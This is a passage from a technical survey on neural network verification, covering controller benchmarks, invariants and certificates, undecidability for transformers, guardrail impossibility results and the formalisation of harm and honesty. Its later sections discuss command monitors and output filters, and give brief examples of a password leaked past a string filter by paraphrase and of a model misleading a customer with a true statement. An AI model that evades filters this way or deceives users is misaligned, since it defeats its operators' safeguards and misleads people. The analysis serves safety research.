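| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 30 | two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | no tool settled it |
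| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | 500 | one tool proved it for a smaller starting set |

The pole benchmark has ten times as many steps as any of the others, because its network acts every 0.02 seconds. The tool CORA could prove the property only for a smaller starting set, with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions and so about 2.6% of the original volume.

For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set of positions "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance from the target. The starting set also leaves little room for error. At its worst corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% makes the proof fail. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded after the range of starting speeds was halved.

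Splitting the starting set helps here as it does for single networks. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces to prove the property. JuliaReach did not split the set and could prove the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

The way a network is trained also affects how quickly it can be verified. One of the two navigation networks was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other.

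Some of these specifications require a vehicle to reach a goal. They mix the two kinds of quantifier, because for every starting state there must be a time t ≤ T at which the vehicle is in the goal region. For one such benchmark, in which a small car has to reach its goal within 10 seconds, JuliaReach proved the stronger property that the car is in the goal region at t = 10 in every run, which leaves no existential quantifier to search over.

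Progress has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before and reported that the returning tools verified one more instance. The benchmarks stayed the same in 2026, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main gain was speed; JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than verifiers can handle when the network runs only once.

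### From one step to every step

A bounded check can also prove a claim about all steps, if it shows that the system cannot leave some safe set. Consider the loop

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.4·ReLU(xₜ)

and suppose that xₜ lies between −1 and 1. Then 0.5xₜ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.4·ReLU(xₜ) lies between 0 and 0.4. Interval bounds therefore place the next state between −0.5 and 0.9, which is inside the interval from −1 to 1. A set that the system never leaves once it is inside is an invariant. The proof that the state always stays in this one is an induction:

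1. **Start:** x₀ is in [−1, 1].
2. **Step:** for every x in [−1, 1], F(x) is in [−0.5, 0.9] and so in [−1, 1].
3. **Conclusion:** xₜ is in [−1, 1] for every t.

The conclusion holds for every t, although the verifier has checked only the second line, which quantifies over a bounded set of states and involves a single copy of F. Unrolling would have needed a larger network for each increase in T and could never have proved the conclusion for every t.

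For a general safety claim, the invariant I has to meet three conditions: it contains Init, it contains no unsafe state, and F(x) is in I for every x in I. The set of safe states often fails the last condition, although the system is safe. Take a state with two numbers, where

xₜ₊₁ = 2yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = xₜ/4

and call a state safe if |x| ≤ 1. The safe set is not an invariant, because y could be 10, which would make the next x equal to 20. One remedy is to choose a smaller set, such as the states with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 0.5. Another is to unroll a little. Two steps turn x into x/2, so if two states in a row are safe, the next one is safe too. If the first two states are safe from every start, all later ones are. This method, called k-induction, uses k copies of F to reach a conclusion about every step.

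### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

For a machine with several state variables, a suitable invariant is rarely a box, and engineers may not be able to guess its shape. They can instead train a second network to describe it. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in Init,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe x,
- if B(x) ≤ 0 then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains Init and no unsafe state. For the loop 0.5x + 0.4·ReLU(x), one can take B(x) = |x| − 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), B is itself a small ReLU network.

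Training adjusts B on sampled states, so it does not prove that the conditions hold at the states in between. A verifier then checks the conditions for all states in a bounded region, so the proof does not depend on how B was found. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training can use it to improve B. The check also has to show that F(x) stays inside the region, because the induction fails if the system can reach states where the verifier has not checked B.

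The cersyve benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 neural network verification competition, consists of such checks. Its control tasks have between two and six state variables. Each instance combines the certificate, the controller and the plant into one network, so an ordinary verifier can handle it. The input region is the whole bounded state space, and the specification has two inequalities, one for safety and one for the invariant. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. SuperSimple found the six counterexamples but none of the proofs.

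A Lyapunov certificate proves more than safety. It is a function V that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region other than the target

Because V decreases as the system runs, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant for any level c, provided that they all lie within the region. The system also approaches the target. For the loop 0.5x + 0.4·ReLU(x) with target 0, V(x) = |x| works. Each step multiplies positive states by 0.9 and negative states by 0.5, so |xₜ| is at most 0.9ᵗ for any start between −1 and 1. Within 44 steps, the state is within 0.01 of the target and stays that close.

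The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests this condition for a controller that stabilises a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each instance covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The ring leaves out the states closest to the target, where V is nearly zero and can barely decrease, so even a small error in the bounds would make the proof fail. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12. Two other tools found some of the counterexamples but proved no instances. A refuted ring contains a state that breaks the condition, so V cannot certify any region that includes the whole ring.

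The average time limit per instance was under half a minute for LSNC-ReLU and about a minute and a half for cersyve. Within that time, a verifier can contribute to a guarantee over an unbounded time horizon, while some ARCH tools need up to an hour to analyze five seconds of flight. This comparison excludes the work of training a certificate, and a controller may not have a certificate that a verifier can check.

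### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory h by hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Unlike a controller in a closed loop, it receives a new outside input at every step, so a claim about it has to cover every sequence x₁, …, xₙ whose items lie in some set D.

Early verifiers for recurrent networks, from around 2019, unrolled them. That requires a separate proof for each length n, and the number of inputs grows along with the number of neurons. If a sensor delivers ten numbers at a time, 100 readings make 1,000 inputs, too many to split one by one. Soon afterwards, researchers began to search for invariants of the memory instead. Take

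hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0 and every xₜ between −1 and 1

If hₜ₋₁ lies between 0 and 2, then hₜ is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and at least 0. The interval from 0 to 2 is therefore an invariant for sequences of any length.

Some memories have no fixed bound. For example, if hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0 and every xₜ between 0 and 0.1, then hₜ can grow without limit. But each step adds at most 0.1, so 0 ≤ hₜ ≤ 0.1t by induction. This gives hₜ ≤ 1 for sequences of up to ten items and hₜ ≤ 100 for sequences of up to a thousand, and the proof is the same length for both.

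Several current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, accept recurrent networks. However, none of the 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition includes one, so that track's results do not show how well these tools handle long sequences. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives guarantees with a stated level of confidence instead of certainty.

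### When an invariant is hard to find

If a system can become unsafe, even after many steps, no invariant can prove it safe. For the loop that multiplies x by 1.1 at each step, the only non-empty invariant between −1 and 1 is the set containing only 0, because every other state eventually leaves that interval.

If a system is safe forever, the set of all states it reaches from Init is an invariant. But this set may be too complicated to write down or check. ReLU verifiers work best with linear inequalities, which describe polygons and their higher-dimensional analogues. If F rotates the plane by one radian about the origin, any disc centred there is an invariant, but no polygon is. Repeated rotations bring the corner farthest from the origin arbitrarily close to every point on the circle it moves around, and most of this circle lies outside the polygon.

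The problem can also arise with ReLU networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm showed that safety over unlimited steps is undecidable, which implies that some safe ReLU loops have no suitable invariant made from finitely many linear inequalities. If every safe loop had one, an algorithm could decide safety by alternating between two searches, unrolling the loop one more step to look for a failure and then testing the next candidate invariant from a list of all possible candidates. One of the searches would always succeed, contradicting the undecidability result.

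In practice, a failed search for an invariant leaves open whether the system is safe. The system may be unsafe, its invariants may be too complicated, or training may have missed a simple one.

### The model of the plant

Every proof about a closed loop also depends on the equations for the plant. LSNC-ReLU replaces the real equations for a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This makes verification easier, but the proof applies only to the approximation. Extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the approximation error.

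The timing of the controller can change the answer. In the ARCH competition, immrax models the network as reacting continuously, while the other tools model it as acting at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved in 2026 that the controller brings the angle into the required range within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

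The plant can also include people. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, a network advises a pilot once a second for ten seconds, and the pilot can often choose among three accelerations. The specification requires safety for every choice, but the tools considered only fixed strategies. For an aircraft that starts with a climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always takes the middle option, but found a violation if the pilot always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer together, so the specification is false for this start. At −19.5 feet per second, both strategies are safe, but ten decisions with three options each allow up to 59,049 sequences, and the proofs for these two strategies do not cover them all.

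*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the environment among the open challenges for systems that learn by trial and error. An engineer can allow for some error by adding a disturbance w to the equations and quantifying over it as well:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.4·ReLU(xₜ) + w, for any w from −0.1 to 0.1

The next state then lies between −0.6 and 1, so the interval from −1 to 1 is still an invariant, even if w changes at every step. If w can reach 0.11, a state of 1 can move to 1.01, and the interval is no longer an invariant. The proof therefore holds for any model error of up to 0.1 per step, but whether the real machine stays within that limit has to be measured.

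## Unbounded text and unbounded reasoning chains

The state of a controlled machine is a fixed-length list of numbers, however long the machine runs. A text can keep growing, and so can a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. For some kinds of model, no algorithm can settle all claims about texts or chains of unlimited length. Whether this limit applies to a given kind of model depends on details such as the precision of its arithmetic.

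### Whether some text makes a transformer accept

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied one of the simplest questions of this type. A transformer encoder reads a whole text and gives a verdict on it, as a spam filter does, instead of writing new text. For an encoder T, the question is

∃w, T(w) = 1

where w ranges over all non-empty texts over a finite vocabulary, and 1 means "accept". Many verification problems contain this one. For example, to prove that T accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, a verifier has to show that T accepts no text in which some key lacks its value.

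The question is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders. These encoders use exact arithmetic and receive the number of each position in the text. Their hardmax attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or divides it equally among tied positions.

The proof translates a tiling puzzle into an encoder. The puzzle specifies a finite list of tile types and rules about which types may stand side by side or one above the other. The task is to build a triangle of any height, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, whose first and last tiles have given types. Such puzzles can simulate any computer program. Each row records the program's memory after one more step, the rules allow only rows that follow correctly from the row above, and the required last tile can appear only if the program stops. An algorithm that solved all these puzzles could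 therefore determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

One can write a triangle of tiles as a text, row by row, so A, BC and DEF become ABCDEF. The encoder has to check tiles that were side by side in the triangle, such as D and E, and tiles that were one above the other, such as C and E. The tile below a tile in row r is r places further along in the text. Two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position. A third layer has one attention head each for the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, and a small ReLU network checks the rules. A fourth layer collects the results. The encoder accepts exactly the texts that describe a correct triangle, so it accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

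The numbers in this construction grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so the question remains undecidable without exact arithmetic if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of that length.

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for softmax, which real transformers use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does, even for encoders with two attention layers and no information about position, which can only count tokens. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem).

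Attention can multiply two counts by averaging twice. Suppose a text of n tokens contains "apple" a times and "pear" b times. If all scores are equal, softmax takes a plain average, so the first layer can give every position the share b/n. A ReLU network keeps this number at the positions with "apple" and replaces it with zero elsewhere. The second layer averages again and gets ab/n². An encoder can use such products to accept exactly the texts for which a² = 2b² + 1. For example, it accepts a text with three apples and two pears, because 9 = 8 + 1.

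### Length limits and fixed-width numbers

With a limit of n tokens, an algorithm can try every text, so the question is decidable for every encoder that a computer can run. Its complexity depends on how n is written, because complexity is measured relative to the length of the question. In unary, n is a row of n strokes, so an accepted text is about as long as the question and serves as short evidence, which makes the problem NP-complete. In binary, a limit of 1,000,000 takes only 20 digits, but the accepted text may have a million tokens. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any yes-or-no question whose evidence can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, which has not been proven for NP-complete problems.

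With fixed-width arithmetic, it is decidable whether an encoder accepts at least one text, even without a length limit. In practice, an encoder's position information often repeats after a fixed number of tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the attention layers of such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long text must contain stretches that can be removed without changing whether the encoder accepts it. If the encoder accepts some text, it therefore also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the encoder's size. As with ReLU networks with unbounded inputs, this bound can be calculated in advance and used in place of a given limit, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. For fixed-width encoders with arbitrary position information, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

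Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, found even higher complexity for another class of transformers that needs only fixed precision. Each attention head selects a single position, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost. A mask can restrict the head to earlier or later positions, and the transformers receive no other information about position. Emptiness (whether a transformer rejects every text) and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same texts) are both EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory. All known methods for such problems can take doubly exponential time.

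The difficulty is that a small transformer can use counting to reject all but extremely long texts. An attention head that selects the nearest earlier match can compare each block of text with the one before it, and so check that a text counts 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on without a mistake. By combining such counters, Bergsträßer and colleagues built transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number N, while the shortest text they accept has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens. For N = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸. A verifier could prove that such a transformer rejects every text of up to a million tokens, even though the transformer accepts a longer one.

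This does not contradict the smaller limit for fixed-width encoders, because those encoders have no masks and their position information repeats. The problem for single-position heads also drops from EXPSPACE-complete to within NEXPTIME if every head attends only to earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost one.

| Transformers | Limit on length | Does some text make the transformer accept? |
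|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, exact or slowly growing precision | none | undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, exact or slowly growing precision | none | undecidable |
| Hardmax, exact precision | n, in unary | NP-complete |
| Hardmax, exact precision | n, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width, repeating position information | none | in NEXPTIME |
| One position per head, with masks | none | EXPSPACE-complete |

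### How a transformer can run any program

An encoder produces its output after one pass through its layers. A model that generates a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. The text therefore serves as memory, and a model of fixed size can carry out computations of any length.

The standard mathematical model of a computer program is the Turing machine, which has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols that it can read and overwrite. Early proofs that transformers can simulate every Turing machine required more bits of precision for longer chains. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed this requirement by using a machine whose memory is a queue and which, at each step, takes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back. Such machines can compute everything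 that Turing machines can. A context window works in much the same way, since each new token enters at one end and, once the window is full, the oldest drops out at the other.

Adding 1 to a binary number shows how this works. Write the number 3 as 1100, with the lowest digit first, and give the model a window of four tokens. Each token also records a state, "carry" or "copy", and the model starts in "carry". At each step it reads the oldest digit in the window and applies these rules:

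- In "carry", replace 1 with 0 and stay in "carry", or replace 0 with 1 and change to "copy".
- In "copy", repeat the digit and stay in "copy".

The model writes 0, 0, 1 and 0. These four tokens now fill the window, and 0010 is the number 4. A transformer can do this with a small ReLU network that contains the rules and one attention head that always attends to the oldest token in the window.

The same construction works for any program. If the program uses s cells of memory and t steps, the transformer needs a window proportional to s and a chain of roughly t × s tokens, while its parameters and their precision stay fixed. Conversely, a program that stores the last s tokens can simulate the transformer with an amount of memory proportional to s. Li and Wang combine the two directions in one equation:

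WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], if s(n) is at least n

Here n is the length of the input. The left side is the class of yes-or-no questions that a transformer of fixed size can answer with a window proportional to s(n) and a chain of any length. The right side is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with memory proportional to s(n). So a longer chain cannot make up for a window too short to hold the memory the computation needs.

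*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) shortened the chain from t × s to t × sᶜ tokens. Adding attention heads and layers makes c as small as desired. For s = 10,000 memory cells and c = ¼, the factor falls from 10,000 to 10, ignoring constants. Both constructions use hardmax. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax is also enough, by simulating machines that store whole numbers in counters instead of symbols on a tape.

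These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training produces a language model that can run arbitrary programs without mistakes.

### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

If the context window can grow as large as a computation requires, an algorithm can convert any computer program P into a transformer that simulates P and answers "yes" exactly when P stops. No algorithm can decide whether every given program stops, so none can decide, for every transformer of this kind, whether it ever answers "yes".

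Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial input-output property. An input-output property depends only on which final answers a system gives to which prompts, and it is non-trivial if some systems have it and others don't. One example is "never gives a forbidden answer, whatever the prompt".

The proof that this example is undecidable starts with a system G that gives a forbidden answer to some prompt. For any program P, one can build a second system that first simulates P in its chain of thought, whatever the prompt, and then behaves like G. If P never stops, the second system never answers, so it never gives a forbidden answer. If P stops, the second system gives the same answers as G, including the forbidden one. Deciding whether the second system has the property would therefore decide whether P stops. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property, with G chosen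 to have the property if a permanently silent system lacks it, and to lack it otherwise.

An agent that runs forever gives no final answer, but its actions can still do harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore proves a version of Rice's theorem for actions, such as commands to a device. The proof of Rice's theorem still works here because the simulation of the program P performs no actions.

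The theorem does not apply to a property that bounds the number of steps. For example, to find out whether an agent deletes a file within 1,000 steps on a given prompt, one can run it for 1,000 steps in a test environment.

### What undecidability means for actual models

The claim that nobody can verify a reasoning model depends on several further premises, and most of them are false or only partly true.

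When a problem is undecidable, no single method works for the whole class of systems, but a proof about one member may still be possible. No general method exists for the class that contains the transformer that adds 1, but a short induction over the digits proves that this transformer works for numbers of any length that contain at least one 0, provided its window is as long as the number. Amer and colleagues give the example of an operating-system kernel that was verified without a procedure for verifying every program. Many cases of the halting problem are also solvable. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on termination tasks from SV-COMP, a software verification competition. It reports that leading models predict whether a program stops almost as accurately as specialised tools do, although they are much worse at giving a valid proof.

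Even a single fixed transformer, given a large enough window, can run any program that its prompt describes, so no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether its chain of thought will end. Also, for any fixed set of true axioms that a program can list, there are safe systems that nobody can prove safe from those axioms. Otherwise, as with invariants, we could decide whether P halts by alternating between running P and searching for a proof that the system built from P and G is safe. Nobody has shown that any language model in use is one of these unprovable cases.

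The assumption of unlimited memory also fails for a model with a fixed window and fixed-width numbers, which has only finitely many states. Suppose such a model always writes the most probable token and its choice depends only on the window. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are eight possible windows, so a chain that doesn't end must repeat a window within eight steps and then loop forever. An algorithm can therefore determine whether the chain ends by running the model until it stops or a window recurs. But a language model's window can hold so many different texts that this search might never finish in practice.

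There is probably no general shortcut, because Li and Wang's equation implies that deciding whether a given transformer reaches a given answer is PSPACE-complete when the window size is written in unary. There can also be more states than the visible window suggests, because a transformer stores intermediate values for earlier tokens, and each layer can pass on information from further back. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, note that with L layers and a window of w tokens, the next token can depend on L(w − 1) + 1 positions. For 50 layers and a window of 1,000, that is 49,951 positions, which is still finite.

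Finiteness helps only if a program can check the property for each text. For example, there are finitely many programs of up to 1,000 characters, so a correct list of those that never delete a file exists, and a filter with this list would make no mistakes. But no algorithm can produce the correct list for every length limit, as Amer and colleagues prove for undecidable policies in general.

Tools and external memory can remove the bound on the number of states. An AI agent that saves notes to files and reads them back is not limited to its context window, and with unlimited storage the halting argument applies again. Real storage is finite, but a one-terabyte disk holds about 8 trillion bits, which gives it about 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states.

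Developers can also enforce rules on a model's tool calls. Suppose a separate program, called a monitor, inspects every command before it runs and blocks all deletions. Then no deletion takes place, for any prompt or any number of steps, because "no deletion so far" is an invariant that every step preserves, whatever the model writes. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact, even though no algorithm can always predict from a program's text whether it will try to delete something. The monitor needs a list of the forbidden commands, and it has to see every command and be able to stop it. It doesn't prevent harm that comes from the content of a permitted action, such as writing a file that somebody later runs.

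For models that sample their tokens, a probability again has to replace "never", and without a length limit, small probabilities can add up. Suppose that each token has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a forbidden phrase, independently of the others. A chain of a billion tokens then has a 63% chance of containing such a phrase, and an endless chain is practically certain to contain one. If each token also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the chain, the probability is only about one in a million. For a model with finitely many states, one can in principle calculate such probabilities by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, but in practice there are far too many states.

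An engineer can guarantee that a reasoning chain of any length never breaks a rule about form. For example, if the sampler gives probability zero to every token that would complete a banned phrase, no chain will contain one. The model may still express the same idea in other words.

### The proof behind NIST's announcement

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails "is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from granting forbidden requests. According to the announcement, the proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and implies that there will always be some prompt that makes a system disregard its rules.

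*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length. Γ is the set of prompts that the system's policy blocks as unacceptable. This set is infinite, because putting harmless text in front of a blocked prompt gives a longer blocked prompt. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement that it does not accept, whatever proof it receives.

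The argument follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The statement that the checker can't accept has the form

every program that outputs x is longer than n

where x is a prompt in Γ and n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for all but finitely many prompts in Γ. Now take a program that goes through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs x. The program is short, because it takes only about log₂ n bits to write down n. For large n, it is shorter than n. If it ever found a proof, it would itself be a short program that outputs x, so the statement that the checker had accepted would be false. Therefore no such proof exists.

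This unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output x, not whether x is harmful or gets past the guardrails. Vassilev first mentions "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy, as an example of a statement to check, but the proof uses the one about program length. The conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow. For example, the theorem holds for a filter that blocks every prompt, yet no prompt evades that filter. The theorem also holds for a filter that blocks exactly the prompts containing the word "bomb", a rule that a simple scan of the prompt enforces perfectly. The search Vassilev describes even needs a program that recognises the members of Γ, and such a program would be a perfect filter for Γ.

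A second theorem covers finite context windows and uses the same statement about program length. In one case of its proof, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement is false for every blocked prompt, and the lack of a proof does not indicate an unprovable truth. The other case repeats the earlier argument and has the same gap between program length and evasion. Because prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of correct verdicts again exists in principle.

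NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare for quick recovery. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, which is much better evidence.

Amer and colleagues prove a theorem about guardrails. Suppose that a model can produce every finite text and that a policy classifies each text as forbidden or permitted. A guardrail algorithm that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists exactly when the policy is decidable, because such an algorithm would itself decide the policy. If the policy is undecidable, every guardrail misclassifies infinitely many texts, since a list of exceptions could correct a finite number of errors and so decide the policy.

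The theorem concerns the number of texts on which errors occur, not how often errors occur in use. For any fixed probability distribution over texts, some finite set contains more than 99.9999% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else lets no forbidden text through and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below one in a million. Building this guard would require a correct verdict for every text in the set. As with the list of safe programs, no single algorithm can always supply these verdicts.

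### Checking one written chain

Proving a property of every chain of thought a model could write is very different from checking one it has written. A written chain is finite, so if each line should follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, a program can check the lines one by one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this distinction: checking a given proof against a list of rules is decidable, but no single verifier can settle arbitrary properties. One reason is Rice's theorem. Another is that much everyday reasoning involves facts about the world or matters of taste, for which no complete set of formal rules exists.

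In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) checked GPT-5's arithmetic reasoning on school-level word problems. The model had to write its solution as labelled operations, such as adding two numbers. A program then checked whether each operation had the right kinds of input, whether the units matched (a chain could not add dollars to apples), and whether a connected path led from the numbers in the question to the answer. The strict version of the test required at least 80% of the steps and 80% of the units to pass.

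Of 1,200 chains, the strict test accepted 514, and 471 of these (91.6%) had the right answer. It rejected 686, of which 291 were right. Acceptance is good evidence of a correct answer but not proof. The threshold of 80% lets some faulty steps through, and a chain can also pass every check and still answer the wrong question. For example, a question might ask how many apples Tom has left after he buys three boxes of four apples and eats two apples. The calculation 3 × 4 = 12 has consistent units and leads from numbers in the question to an answer, but the correct answer is ten.

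A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks that every step of a formal mathematical proof is valid. If a system releases an answer only after a sound checker has accepted its proof, every answer it releases has a valid proof. This holds for all prompts and for reasoning chains of any length, but the system may often release no answer.

How the model found the proof does not matter, as with a verifier's certificates. This is useful because the visible chain can omit much of the computation. Zhou and Lu describe looped transformers, which apply the same layers L times before writing each token. In their construction, each token represents L steps of the simulated machine, so a limit of 1,000 tokens with L = 50 allows 50,000 steps, and only every fiftieth state appears in the text.

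## From a proved formula to a claim about model behaviour

A sound proof checker guarantees that a formula is true. People who deploy a language model usually want to know something that they would put in words, such as that the model is honest. To get from that sentence to a proof, somebody has to write it as a formula, name the set each quantifier ranges over, choose the bounds and find the computing time. Four claims get different distances along this route:

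| Claim | Formula | Range and bound | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture keeps its class under changes of up to 2/255 | yes | a box around one picture | up to 1,000 seconds per picture, with some timeouts | none, for many pictures |
| A model never writes a listed string | yes | all prompts of up to n tokens | about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs for n = 1,000 | cost |
| A model never helps with a harmful task | only with a stand-in for "harmful" | prompts and the situations behind them | unknown | the formula |
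| A model is honest | only with a stand-in for truth or belief | prompts and facts, or prompts and internal values | unknown | the formula |

### A picture and a password

The claim about the picture is local robustness with ε = 2/255, so its formula, region and bound are ready before anyone runs a verifier. α,β-CROWN proved it for one CIFAR-10 network on 66% of the test pictures. The formula covers only changes of at most two grey levels in each pixel value. If a cloud darkened the whole scene by three grey levels, hardly anyone would notice, but the new picture would lie outside the region.

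For the string, suppose that a company wants its assistant never to write the password "tulip7". Let M(s) be the model's response to the prompt s if it always picks the most probable token and stops after a fixed number of tokens. The claim is

∀s ∈ Sₙ, "tulip7" does not occur in M(s)

where Sₙ is again the set of all sequences of at most n tokens. A one-line program can check any given response, and the set is finite, so the formula is complete. The obstacle is the number of prompts. A proof covering all of them at once would have to bound a whole language model, and the best verifiers still struggle with transformers a tiny fraction of that size. For a model that follows instructions, the claim is probably false anyway, because one of the prompts is "Repeat after me: tulip7".

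An output filter that cuts a response off before the password is complete guarantees that no prompt, whatever its length, produces a response containing the password. Banning a phrase from reasoning chains works the same way. The filter has to compare characters rather than tokens, because different token sequences can spell the same string. The proof holds for every model, including one with random weights, so it provides no information about how this particular model behaves.

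The company wanted to keep the password secret, but the response "a Dutch spring flower, then the number of days in a week" passes the filter and reveals the password.

### Harm depends on more than the text

For harmful tasks, one could try the formula

∀s ∈ Sₙ, Harm(s, M(s)) = 0

where Harm is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the response helps with a harmful task. No such program can be right in every case, however much computing power it has. Suppose that two people ask which cleaning products they should never mix, one to clean a bathroom safely and the other to hurt somebody. The prompts and responses are identical, so Harm returns the same value for both, and for one of them that value is wrong. A person can also split a harmful task into ten innocent-looking questions and put some of them to another company's model. The formula would then have to cover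 sets of conversations, some of which the first company never sees.

An engineer can replace Harm with a trained classifier, as Wadhwa and colleagues did for toxic text. This gives a formula that a program can check, but a proof of it would show only that the classifier never flags the model's responses as harmful. The model could still give harmful responses that the classifier mislabels as harmless.

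Another option is to add a variable w for the situation, covering who is asking, why, and what happens afterwards. If the formula then requires no harm for all w, nearly every useful answer violates it, since there is usually some situation in which the answer would help someone do damage. A model that refuses everything would come much closer to satisfying the formula. The formula could instead limit the probability of harm, but then somebody has to supply a mathematical model of how often each situation occurs and what follows from it.

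### Two meanings of honesty

Suppose a model writes that a shop closes at five. If it has stored five but the shop closes at another time, the statement is false but not dishonest. If it has stored six but the shop changed its closing time to five that morning, the statement is true but dishonest. So "every statement in M(s) is true" and "M writes only what it believes" are different formulas, and neither implies the other.

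The version about truth needs a program that decides whether a statement is true. This is easy for sums, but requires current data for shop hours. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a strict definition of this type. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

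Suppose a program P asks a system that makes no false claims whether P will ever stop. If the system answers "it never stops", P stops at once. Otherwise, P runs forever. Either answer would be false, so the system has to decline to answer, and P then runs forever. A person who assumes that the system makes no false claims can work this out and correctly say that P never stops, but the system cannot. The result is correct, but it has little to do with everyday honesty, because a system that declines to answer has not lied.

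The version about belief needs a way to read beliefs from a network's internal values. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows conditions on hidden neurons, so one could train a small second network, called a probe, to predict from those neurons whether the model treats a statement as true. The formula would require the probe's prediction to match what the model writes. This brings back a version of the embedding gap, because the probe stands in for belief as a box of numbers stood in for sentences. Researchers would fit the probe to ordinary statements, and no proof shows that it still tracks belief on the rare prompts where deception would do the most harm.

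Even a perfect probe would miss some deception. If a model acting as a sales assistant writes "no customer has reported a fault this week" about a product that went on sale an hour ago, the statement is true, and the model may well represent it as true, but the statement misleads the customer.

### The specification gap

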